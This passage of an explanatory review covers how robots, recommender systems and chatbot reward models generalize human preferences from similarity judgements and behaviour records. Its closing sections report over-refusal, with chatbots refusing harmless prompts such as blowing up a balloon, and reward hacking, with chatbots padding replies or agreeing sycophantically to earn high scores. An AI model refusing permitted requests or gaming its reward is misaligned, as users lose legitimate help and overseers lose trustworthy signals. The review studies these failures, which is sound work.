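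The learned embedding was twice as good at predicting the two features. It also improved predictions of people's preferences, but by much less than in simulation. The choice of embedding accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy, and almost half when simulated preferences replaced the participants' own. Noise in the participants' preferences therefore explains part of why the gain was smaller.

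Noisy similarity answers probably explain more of it. The participants watched three-dimensional movements on a flat screen, and some judged the same movements differently when they saw them from another angle. Some also struggled to trade off the two features. If A and B match in height while B and C match in distance from the laptop, a person has to decide which feature matters more before saying which pair is more alike. That decision may depend on the task, so Bobu and colleagues concede that similarity answers might not be entirely independent of preferences. They suggest choosing later questions based on the features the system has already identified, which could make the comparisons easier.

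The study also does not show which features people would use on their own. The researchers described the two features to participants in advance, and they acknowledge that they had "almost 'engineered'" the representation they wanted to recover. They call for a study of people who already live with a robot.

### From robot arms to moral judgements

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested a similar idea using descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or taking a friend to a concert. They asked 200 people to rate how similar pairs of actions were, and collected more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people each rated the actions on one of ten scales, including morality, fairness and honesty.

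A program then had to learn one of these scales. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions and received roughly the average human score for it. It used a kernel method with a fixed similarity measure to predict the scores of other actions. After training on 25 of the actions, it had to choose among the other 25 without feedback. The similarity measures came from 20 language and embedding models from 2024 or earlier. Their correlations with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest.

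Models that agreed more closely with people led to better choices among the unseen actions. For morality, agreement correlated at 0.63 with the average score and at −0.69 with the number of immoral choices. Most of the other scales showed the same pattern, but for the difficulty of an action, agreement did not help with unseen cases. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on individual abilities for a shared measure to capture it.

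A model that agrees more with people might also be better in other ways. To check, the researchers gradually blended each model's similarities with the human ones, and performance improved as the human share grew. They also compared the human ratings with a deliberately irrelevant measure, which treated two actions as alike if their descriptions were about the same length. The table gives the results for unseen actions. A "bad" choice is one that scored below 50 out of 100.

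| Scale learned | Average score, human similarity | Average score, length similarity | Bad choices per 1,000, human | Bad choices per 1,000, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 71.3 | 51.6 | 18 | 438 |
| Fairness | 85.4 | 51.1 | 3 | 430 |
| Honesty | 71.9 | 47.9 | 75 | 547 |
| Compassion | 57.5 | 39.6 | 410 | 562 |

Length is an easy measure to beat, and even when the program used people's judgments of similarity, 41% of its choices fell on the uncompassionate side of the scale.

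The evidence that human-like similarity makes learning safer is mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, models that agreed more with people led to slightly more bad choices during learning. Wynn and colleagues reply that the extra bad choices scored just below 50 and that severely bad ones became much rarer. Average scores during learning were also higher, which fits that explanation.

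The most direct evidence that a good similarity measure lets a program learn from fewer examples comes from simulations in which the researchers corrupted a perfect measure by varying amounts. The less they corrupted it, the fewer rounds the program needed. But they had derived the perfect measure from the very scores the program was trying to learn, so it already contained much of the information the program needed. With a sufficiently bad measure, the program did worse than one that used no measure and learned about each action separately.

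A simple formula shows which similarity judgements matter most. Suppose two actions have scores y₁ and y₂, measured from a neutral zero. Both have similarity c to a new action and similarity p to each other, and every action has similarity 1 to itself. The kernel method then predicts

score of the new action = c (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

With both scores at 1, c = 0.6 and p = 0.5, the prediction is 0.8. If the measure puts c at 0.3, the prediction falls to 0.4. An equally large mistake about p, putting it at 0.2, raises the prediction to 1.0, an error half as large. The human data fit this. For morality on unseen actions, agreement on pairs of one rated and one unrated action had a correlation of 0.77 with the average score, compared with 0.50 for agreement on pairs of rated actions. A system that can ask only a few questions should therefore ask how unrated situations relate to rated ones.

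Wynn and colleagues also let nine chatbots choose actions directly from the descriptions. The chatbots made almost no immoral choices, and the correlation between their agreement with human similarity judgements and their average score was only 0.10. Chatbots have already learned much about widely shared moral judgements, so asking people about similarity probably adds more when preferences are personal, such as where someone wants their coffee.

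### Asking for features instead

A system could also ask people directly which features matter, as Peng and colleagues did in the mushroom study. This can provide more information per answer than a similarity question, where the person only picks one of three pairs. For example, if someone explains a choice between two six-feature mushrooms by naming two features, the system can swap the other four in every combination to get up to 15 further comparisons (2⁴ − 1).

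But the explanation applies to only one preference. Peng and colleagues give the example of a chef who wants delicious mushrooms and a collector who wants exotic-looking ones. The chef's reasons would be little help in predicting what the collector wants, but the chef's similarity answers might still help, provided the chef pays some attention to looks. The mushroom method and ReCouPLe also require people to put their reasons into words, whereas similarity questions suit people who can recognise that two movements are alike but can't say why.

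People's explanations can be useful even when they are untidy. Peng and colleagues also tested their method on flight bookings with eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. A program generated the preferences, but people had described them in their own words, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 worked out which features each description mentioned. The resulting reward models needed fewer comparisons than models trained on comparisons alone.

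The mushroom study's evidence on effort is less convincing. The group that compared mushrooms feature by feature took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than the comparisons-only group, while the group that also wrote descriptions reported no extra difficulty. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters feels more natural, but the people who wrote descriptions had more work to do, and the difference could easily be chance in such small groups.

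*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 100 robotics papers and concluded that representations closer to people's always require more human effort. SIRL can need hundreds of answers, although many users can share the work. Learning individual preferences afterwards could also take less effort. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues) proposes skipping any comparison that would not change how the learned reward ranks or chooses behaviour.

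Some newer work asks people to judge behaviour without asking about similarity. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of movements matches an expert's. People who saw this score while designing reward functions produced better ones with less mental effort, though the work remained laborious. The researchers then trained reward models to maximise the score directly. A high score shows agreement on the movements the expert has compared, but the expert never says which other movements are similar to them.

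### When similarity depends on the question

In an embedding, A is as close to B as B is to A. Tversky (1977) showed in *Features of Similarity* that people's similarity judgements aren't always symmetric. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 also rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed between groups. Ratings were higher when the less prominent country was compared to the more prominent one than the reverse.

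Tversky explained this with the *contrast model*, which treats each item as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θ f(shared) − α f(only in a) − β f(only in b)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and the other letters are weights (this α is unrelated to the margin in the triplet loss). When people ask how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose the features two countries share have an f of 4, those unique to the more prominent country have an f of 6, and those unique to the other have an f of 2. If the shared features have a weight of 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the similarity of the less prominent country to the more prominent one is 4 − 1 − 1.2 = 1.8. In the other direction it is 4 − 3 − 0.4 = 0.6.

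This is only a minor problem for SIRL's question, because "which two are most alike?" has no direction, and the contrast model predicts symmetry in that case. Tversky also accepted symmetry as a useful approximation in many contexts. But extrapolation does have a direction. A user who lets the robot carry a full mug over the laptop would surely allow an empty one, but permission for the empty mug is little evidence that the user would allow a full one. A reward model on top of an embedding can represent that difference if the embedding still encodes how full the mug is, but a weighted average of ratings, as in the diary example, can't.

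SIRL also treats picking the two most similar movements as equivalent to picking the odd one out. Tversky found that similarity and difference are not always opposites. In one group, 67% said West and East Germany were more similar than Ceylon and Nepal. In another, 70% said the two Germanies were more different. People knew more about the Germanies, so they could think of more shared features and more differences. Three movements of the same arm are unlikely to differ so much in familiarity, but a user's belongings might differ that much.

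The other items shown may also affect which ones people judge to be alike. Tversky asked which of three countries was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. He concluded that the options change which features people use to group countries, and so change the similarities themselves. If so, the third movement in a SIRL question could change how alike the other two seem.

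A simpler explanation is that people who think Austria resembles the Nordic countries can choose Norway instead of Sweden. The two together received 40%, only 9 points below Sweden's original share. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this explanation in four preregistered studies by also asking people to rank the options. Adding Norway can draw choices away from Sweden, but it should not affect whether people rank Sweden above Hungary unless the similarities themselves have changed. They reproduced the shift in choices, though it was smaller, and found no reliable effect on the rankings overall, although one of the four studies showed a shift of 17.5 points.

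*Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) reports a finding that is harder to reconcile with an embedding. People reliably judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No single set of distances can satisfy all three judgements, so a network trained on them must get at least one wrong.

### Judging by looks

People may also judge similarity by appearance when their preference depends on something else. Suppose the diary owner is asked which two of three actions are most alike: opening the diary, opening the recipe notebook or unlocking the owner's phone. The owner might well pair the diary with the notebook when shown photographs, but would probably pair it with the phone when told what each object contains. The participants whose answers changed with the camera angle had a milder form of this problem, even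 though they knew which features mattered.

Wynn and colleagues asked people only how similar two actions were, without saying in what respect. Their list includes refusing to hike with a friend who has pulled a calf muscle and refusing to golf with one's wife because she forgot to buy chips. Both actions turn down an outing, but only the first is considerate. The ratings helped the program learn morality, so people can't have relied on surface resemblance alone. The researchers didn't ask a comparison group about *moral* similarity, so the study doesn't show how much a more specific question would have helped.

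A designer could ask a user, "In which two cases would you want the robot to do the same thing?" This directs the user's attention to what matters, but the answer depends on what they want that day. It would be less useful once their wishes changed, and the designer asked about similarity in order to cope with such changes.

### Whose judgement counts

In the SIRL study, an embedding trained on nine people's answers worked about as well for the tenth person as one that also included the tenth person's answers. That is encouraging for robots serving new users, but all ten people had heard the same description of the same two features.

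People who weigh the same features differently can share an embedding fairly safely, because each has their own reward model, but sharing is riskier when they notice different features. Suppose nine users ignore whether a mug tilts, while the tenth fills cups to the brim. The nine will often call two movements alike even though one spills the tenth user's coffee, and training on the pooled answers may remove tilt from the embedding. SIRL worked best when the embedding stayed fixed while the robot learned preferences. If that fixed embedding lacks tilt, the tenth user can't teach the robot to keep the mug level, however many ratings they give.

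Averaging can hide disagreement in a similar way. If half the raters rate the similarity of two actions as 0 and half rate it as 100, the average of 50 represents none of them. Wynn and colleagues averaged the answers of English-speaking internet users in the United States, and say that these don't represent all perspectives. They suggest studying whether a measure fitted to one individual would help with scales such as difficulty. Each of their surveys contained 140 pairs, so one person would have to complete almost nine surveys to rate every pair of just 50 actions once.

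## Recommender systems: whether past choices show what a person wants next

Asking people which items are similar would take far too long for a catalogue of millions of books or videos, so recommender systems rely mostly on records of what people clicked, watched and bought. Companies already collect these records, which cover far more people than any survey. The dispute is over whether these records are enough to show which items are alike for predicting what someone wants.

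### Similar descriptions and shared customers

*Content-based* systems compare items by their descriptions, such as genre, price or text. The nearest-neighbour method that sorted shirts and socks by name was content-based. *Collaborative filtering* treats two items as alike if the same people chose them, regardless of their descriptions.

*Inferring Networks of Substitutable and Complementary Products* (McAuley, Pandey and Leskovec, 2015) explains the version of collaborative filtering that Amazon made public in 2003. It computes the cosine similarity between two items' sets of customers, which is the number of customers they share divided by the square root of the product of their customer totals. Suppose 100 people bought a beekeeping memoir, 400 bought a spy novel, and 60 bought both. The similarity is 60 / √(100 × 400) = 0.3. If another beekeeping book also has 100 buyers but shares only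 10 with the memoir, their similarity is 0.1. Collaborative filtering therefore places the memoir closer to the spy novel than to the other beekeeping book.

A memoir and a novel might appeal to the same readers because they share a dry humour that neither blurb mentions. The main argument for collaborative filtering is that it can detect this shared appeal from people's choices, without anyone having to describe it or decide in advance which features matter. But the purchase data would look the same if a bookshop had displayed the two books side by side.

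Collaborative filtering also can't recommend an item that nobody has chosen, whereas a content-based system can use the item's description. McAuley and colleagues compared the two approaches on clothing. Collaborative filtering identified related products 10 to 100 times more precisely than chance, and their own program, which used the text of reviews, was about ten times more precise than that. The comparison was unfair to collaborative filtering, though, because the researchers had no individual purchase records and had to use the much smaller sets of people who had reviewed each product.

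### Similarities that depend on an arbitrary scale

Many recommenders compress the records into embeddings. In *matrix factorisation*, every user and every item has an embedding, or vector, and the dot product of the two predicts how much the user will like the item. Developers often also use the cosine similarity between item vectors to find similar items. In the Netflix paper *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed that these similarities can be arbitrary even when the predictions are not.

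Take two films with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is 0, so their cosine similarity is 0 too. Now triple the first coordinate of both films and divide every user's first coordinate by three. The films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity is

(3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

The table follows one user through this change and through the same change to the second coordinate.

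| Scale | Film vectors | Cosine similarity | User vector | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.9 and 0.3 |
| First coordinate tripled | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.9 and 0.3 |
| Second coordinate tripled | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.8 | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.9 and 0.3 |

All three models recommend the same films to the same people, so testing their predictions can't distinguish them. But a "more like this" list based on cosine similarity could rank the second film near the top under one scale and near the bottom under another.

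Whether this freedom exists depends on the training objective. Let X be the table of which users chose which items. Training looks for two smaller tables, A and B, that make XABᵀ as close to X as possible. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

- ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The double bars stand for the sum of the squares of all the numbers in a table. The terms after λ are penalties that discourage the model from fitting noise. Tripling a column of B and dividing the same column of A by three leaves ABᵀ unchanged. The first objective contains A and B only as that product, so it has the same value at every scale and the cosine similarities are arbitrary. The second penalises user vectors and item vectors separately. Tripling the first coordinate raises the squared lengths of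 the two film vectors from 4 to 20 in total, so the scale affects the penalty and training settles on one solution. (Rotating all the vectors together is still possible, but that doesn't change any cosine.)

Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique similarities from the second objective are the best ones. They cite experiments in which the first objective predicted held-out choices better, so a developer who picks a model by its predictive accuracy may end up with arbitrary similarities. In an extreme case, where the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one permitted scale gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero. When the researchers simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three reasonable scales gave very different results for which items belonged together. The proofs cover only linear models, but the researchers expect similar or worse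 problems in deep networks.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem is a failure to normalise. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, as CLIP's training does, stretching a coordinate usually violates that constraint. Normalising after training doesn't help, because cosine similarity already divides by the lengths, and by then the arbitrary scale has affected the angles. Bouhsine accepts that the criticism applies to recommenders trained on ordinary dot products. Both sides also support training directly on cosine similarity, a remedy Steck and colleagues had already suggested.

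Bouhsine's proof that normalising removes all the freedom has a gap, because stretching one coordinate can cancel out shrinking another. Once the two film vectors have been shortened to length 1, multiplying the squares of their first coordinates by 1.8 and those of their second coordinates by 0.2 leaves both lengths at 1 but raises the similarity from 0 to 0.8. A third film at (1, 0) rules this out, because the same change would alter its length. A large and varied catalogue will almost always contain enough such items, so the reply should hold in practice. The similarities then have definite values, but they still come from records of choices, and people choose things for different reasons.

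### After buying a phone

Someone comparing phones may want to see more phones, but someone who has just bought one is more likely to need a case or a charger. Economists call products that people buy instead of each other *substitutes* and those they buy to go with each other *complements*. A recommender that treats a purchase as approval and looks for the most similar product will offer the new owner another phone.

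McAuley and colleagues built a program called Sceptre to tell substitutes from complements. They collected data on 9 million Amazon products, with 144 million reviews and 237 million links between products. They treated links of the type "users who viewed x also viewed y" as examples of substitutes, and "users who bought x also bought y" as examples of complements. Sceptre sorts the words of the reviews into topics. It uses the topics two products share to predict whether they are related, and the topics on which they differ to predict the direction of the link. The direction matters because it makes sense to suggest a spare battery to someone buying a laptop, but not the reverse.

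During training, the researchers used substitutes as examples of pairs that are not complements, and vice versa. The table shows each method's accuracy in predicting whether a link existed and its direction.

| Method | Clothing, substitutes | Clothing, complements | Electronics, substitutes | Electronics, complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 60.3% | 57.7% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| Amazon's product categories | 78.7% | 61.1% | 87.3% | 60.2% |
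| Topics learned without the links | 70.6% | 66.0% | 89.9% | 61.9% |
| Sceptre | 96.7% | 94.1% | 95.7% | 88.8% |

Content-based similarity works fairly well for finding substitutes, since two phones, for example, share a category and are described in similar words. For complements, it is barely better than guessing. Guessing scores above 50% because it usually predicts no link, which is the more common answer.

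People then judged recommendations for 200 items of clothing. For substitutes, they preferred Amazon's own "also viewed" lists, which come from browsing records, to recommendations from Sceptre, a text model. For complements, they overwhelmingly preferred Sceptre. Shoppers often buy several pairs of jeans at once, so "also bought" lists mix substitutes with complements, while Sceptre's training had separated the two.

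The phones were similar, but their similarity did not show what the buyer wanted next. An outcome-based measure would have helped, because the purchase changes the buyer's situation by meeting the need for a phone. The measure would have to depend on the product, since someone who enjoys a detective novel may want ten more. McAuley and colleagues did not measure how often shops make this mistake or what customers want after a purchase.

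Records of behaviour can still help distinguish substitutes from complements. Sceptre learned the distinction from Amazon's records, which kept viewing separate from buying. *Extracting Complements and Substitutes from Sales Data* (Tian, Lautz and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Oxford and the supermarket chain Tesco, identified both relationships from sales records alone. This can work because, for example, shoppers rarely buy two brands of butter together but tend to buy either brand with bread.

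### When the title caused the click

People click on a video before they have seen it, so they are largely responding to its title and cover image. *Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a recommender learns from these clicks. A misleading title attracts clicks, the recommender shows the video to more people, and their clicks become further training data in the video's favour.

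Unlike the spurious features that misled the robots, the title did cause the click. A system that traced clicks to their causes could still recommend more videos with misleading titles. The mistake comes earlier, when the system treats a click as a favourable rating.

Wang and colleagues try to correct the mistake using only clicks. Their model gives each item two scores for each user. One, m, reflects how well the item as a whole suits the user. The other, t, lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the pull of the title alone. Training fits the product m × t to the clicks, and also fits t to them separately. To rank the items, the program then subtracts the score each would have if only its title were known, replacing m with the user's average over all items, c:

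m × t − c × t = (m − c) × t

Suppose c is 2. An honest video with a dull title has m = 3 and t = 0.5, and a disappointing video with an exciting title has m = 1.8 and t = 0.9. The ordinary scores are 1.5 and 1.62, so the disappointing video ranks higher. With the corrected scores, 0.5 and −0.18, the honest video comes first. A good title still raises the corrected score of a video that suits the user better than average, but it lowers the score of one that suits them worse.

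The researchers tested the method on about 1.5 million clicks from TikTok and 1.4 million from Adressa, a news data set. They counted a recommendation as correct only if the user clicked on the item and then "liked" it. On TikTok, 39% of clicks ended in a like, compared with 69% in Adressa. The table gives the average share of a user's liked test items that appeared among the top 20 recommendations.

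| Training method | TikTok | Adressa |
|---|---|---|
| All clicks, all features | 6.35% | 16.12% |
| All clicks, content only | 6.28% | 15.73% |
| Only clicks that ended in a like | 5.20% | 16.11% |
| Title modelled separately, nothing subtracted | 6.65% | 16.98% |
| Title modelled separately, its effect subtracted | 6.83% | 17.12% |

The full method improved on ordinary training by 5% to 11% across all the measures in the study. Most of the gain came from modelling the title separately during training, and the rest came from the subtraction. Ignoring titles made the recommendations slightly worse, since an accurate title gives information about the content. Training only on liked clicks did worst of all on TikTok, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the loss of data.

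The method uses causal information that is unusually easy to get, because the site's layout shows what people can see before they click and nobody has to ask users for their reasons. Measuring whether people were glad they had watched would address the problem more directly, but the "likes" in this study are only a rough measure of this. On TikTok they included finishing the video, and on Adressa they meant spending more than 30 seconds on an article. An irritated reader could easily spend that long looking for what the headline had promised.

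### Rejecting a video on YouTube

A rejection seems less ambiguous than a click. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested whether rejecting a YouTube video leads to fewer similar recommendations. The study was done for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly assigned each person's button to send YouTube one of four signals ("dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or removal from the watch history) or, for a placebo group, no signal (Mozilla, *Quantitative study*).

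Of 22,722 participants, 6,147 rejected at least one video, and together they rejected 30,314. Research assistants then judged 44,434 pairs, each made up of a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended to the same person later. They labelled the later recommendation "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video. Compared with the placebo group, Mozilla found the following reductions in bad recommendations:

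- "Don't recommend channel": 43%
- Removal from watch history: 29%
- "Dislike": 12%
- "Not interested": 11%

These percentages apply to pairs that the researchers had mostly selected to include many likely matches. Bad recommendations were much rarer overall. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter on the experiment, estimates that they made up about 2.3% of pairs in the placebo group. The experiment needed a placebo group because bad recommendations became rarer over time even without feedback.

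*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result for the same "not interested" button. Simulated accounts watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly pressed the button to get rid of that topic. This removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each and carried on using YouTube normally, so what they watched afterwards may have counteracted their rejections. The button can evidently work for someone persistent, though 44% of the people Liu and colleagues surveyed didn't know it existed.

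One difficulty is that viewers can reject a video without saying what they disliked about it. A participant in Mozilla's study removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough and what it did to her bones. Over the following months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos in the same format, including ones about a father who ate silica gel and a student who ate old pasta. The viewer might have disliked the format, the medical details or just that one story. Mozilla's assistants also had to guess, because they judged similarity using a written policy rather than asking the people who had rejected the videos. Mozilla acknowledges that one rejection perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic. In *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, Bonggolto quotes a YouTube spokesperson who objected that the study ignored how YouTube's systems work.

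YouTube did not extend most rejections as far as the assistants thought it should, whatever similarity measure it uses internally. Causal similarity would have helped, because knowing the reason for a rejection would show how far to extend it. The most effective button comes closest to this because it lets the user identify the channel as the problem. In the group that used it, the share of later recommendations from a rejected channel fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%. A short follow-up question about whether the user objected to the channel, the topic or the style might do more, but neither study tested one.

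### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media sites rank posts largely by *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply, share or linger. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking gives people what they say they want. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

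People rated the engagement-based selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and for political tweets they rated it 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The simulation chose from only about 20 tweets per person and used people's actual answers about them. A real site would have to predict the answers for millions of posts that nobody had rated.

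Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied which kinds of engagement cause the mismatch. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.302. But the values that X's ranking amplified among those posts correlated at −0.150 with the users' own. The table breaks this down by party and compares it with users' own behaviour.

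| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified by the ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Following, liking and reposting match people's stated values fairly well, but replying doesn't, probably because people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the system treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the person similar posts and provoke more angry replies.

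Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and the engagement data behind it cover only 961 events from 149 people. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037). Stated values are also an imperfect measure of what someone wants to read, since a person who values harmony may still enjoy an argument. If the explanation is right, the failure is again causal, because the ranking combines actions that people take for opposite reasons. Separating replies made in agreement from those made in anger would then help, even without a survey.

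Some companies now ask users directly what they want. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learns from surveys shown between short videos. Users rate from 1 to 5 how closely a video fits what interests them, as PPC Land explains in *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today reports that, by Meta's figures, recommendations matched users' true interests 48.3% of the time before the change and more than 70% afterwards. Meta also reports higher engagement and retention, which suggests that asking people what they want need not drive them away. The surveys cover only a tiny fraction of the videos, so the model still has to extend each answer to videos nobody was asked about.

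## Language models: whether look-alike examples teach the right preference

Developers can't write an example for every situation a chatbot will meet, so the chatbot has to generalize from the examples it gets. Developers can collect examples that resemble the cases they worry about, relying on perceptual similarity. Or they can choose examples that convey why a reply or action is good, even if these look nothing like those cases, relying on causal similarity. Researchers have compared the two approaches more directly with language models than with robots or recommender systems.

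### Reward models that favour length and agreement

A recommender can rate a video highly because its title is exciting, and a chatbot's reward model can similarly score replies on features that don't make them better. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models may give higher scores to longer replies or to replies that agree with the user even when the user is wrong (*sycophancy*), and that particular words may also affect the score. People often prefer longer replies, perhaps because they contain more detail, so length goes with high ratings in the training data. But a chatbot then trained to earn high scores can get them by padding its replies.

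In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a causal graph to describe the problem. A prompt and its reply contain hidden causal factors, such as whether a solution is correct, and hidden non-causal factors, such as length or tone. In an ordinary reward model, arrows run from both kinds to the score, so a chatbot can raise its score by changing the length alone. The researchers want to remove the arrow from the non-causal factors to the score, so that changing only those factors doesn't affect it.

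Their method, CausalRM, starts with the embedding that a language model produces for a prompt and reply. Four components then train together:

- An encoder turns the embedding into two lists of numbers, one meant for causal factors and one for everything else. A penalty limits how much information each list can hold.
- A reward head computes the score from the causal list alone, and learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula.
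- A decoder tries to rebuild the original embedding from both lists, which discourages the encoder from simply discarding information.
- An adversarial head tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal list. Training works out how the encoder would have to change to help this head, then changes the encoder in the opposite direction.

CausalRM predicted people's choices slightly better than a standard reward model. Accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.1% on familiar kinds of mathematics problems and from 83.0% to 85.6% on unfamiliar ones. For dialogue, it rose from 70.6% to 72.3% on familiar data and from 59.7% to 62.3% on unfamiliar data. The difference was larger when the researchers used each reward model to train a language model. The language model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the familiar kinds of mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for the one trained with the standard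 reward model.

InfoRM, one of the rival methods, is another example of how little held-out accuracy can reveal about the results of training. It also limits the information in the embedding but doesn't split it. It correctly predicted 66.1% of the comparisons on familiar mathematics, less than two points below the standard model, but the language model trained with it solved only 48.0% of the problems, down from 66.9% before that training.

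To test whether reward models rely on surface features, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred replies in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they made these additions independently, only the preferred reply had the phrase in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected reply had it in 4%. A reward model that chose the reply with the phrase and guessed in the remaining 32% of pairs would then be right 80% of the time, better than any of the models did on the original dialogue data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both kinds of reply, so relying on it no longer helped. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points to 70.6%.

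The design of CausalRM doesn't fully explain this good result. The training objective separates information that predicts people's choices from information that doesn't. Because the planted phrase did predict them, the reward head and the adversarial head should both push it into the causal list. The limit on information may have kept the phrase out, but it doesn't distinguish phrases from reasons, so this result doesn't guarantee that CausalRM will resist other shortcuts.

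### When the data can reveal the real reasons

Ng and colleagues looked for such an assurance by asking when the real factors behind ratings are *identifiable*, meaning that the data determine them uniquely, except for how the program encodes them. If the factors aren't identifiable, several explanations fit the same ratings equally well, as the three reward models did in the diary example.

The first theorem applies when the developer already suspects a particular feature, such as length, and can measure it. The program can recover all the factors that are statistically independent of length, provided that changing the length changes the probability of everything that depends on the remaining factors. A reward model trained only on the recovered factors can't respond to length or to anything correlated with it. If longer replies tend to be more complete, the method may discard completeness,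 which people care about.

The second theorem needs no suspect. It uses differences among the people who give the ratings, and assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors. Suppose one rater goes by accuracy, clarity and length, while another goes by accuracy, clarity and flattery. They share accuracy and clarity, so those are the factors to keep. (The proof needs at least as many different sets of weights as there are factors, so two raters would not be enough in practice.)

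The method works only if every rater cares about all the real factors and no spurious feature influences every rater. If length sways every rater, the method counts it as a real factor, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't distinguish a shared bias from a real factor. The method would also discard a genuine preference that only some raters hold. It is therefore better suited to finding values that raters share than to learning what one user wants. More ratings from similar people may not help, because the spurious influences have to vary across raters, as they had to vary across tasks for ReCouPLe.

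The experiments with text tested only the first case, in which the suspect feature is known. In the first experiment, users suggested an answer to a question, and the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly accompanied correct replies in the training data. The researchers then weakened that association by varying amounts. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 47%, while the new method's never fell below 63%. In the second, favourable shoe reviews mentioned colour during training and unfavourable ones mentioned size. The ordinary model's accuracy fell to 31%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it scored reviews by whether they mentioned colour. The new method's lowest accuracy was 60%. These are large improvements, but the models were small, and 60% is still poor for a choice between two options.

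### Refusing a question because of its wording

Surface features can also make a chatbot too cautious. A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that use similar words, a problem called *over-refusal*. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that was trained to refuse requests such as how to blow up a house and then refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

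XSTest, an early test of this problem from 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones (*Narration-of-Thought*, 2026). In August 2026, Jordan screened six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). The models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection built for the same purpose. Some of those refusals may be errors by the two AI judges, which were more likely to mistake an answer for a refusal than a refusal for an answer, but such errors can hardly explain so large a gap.

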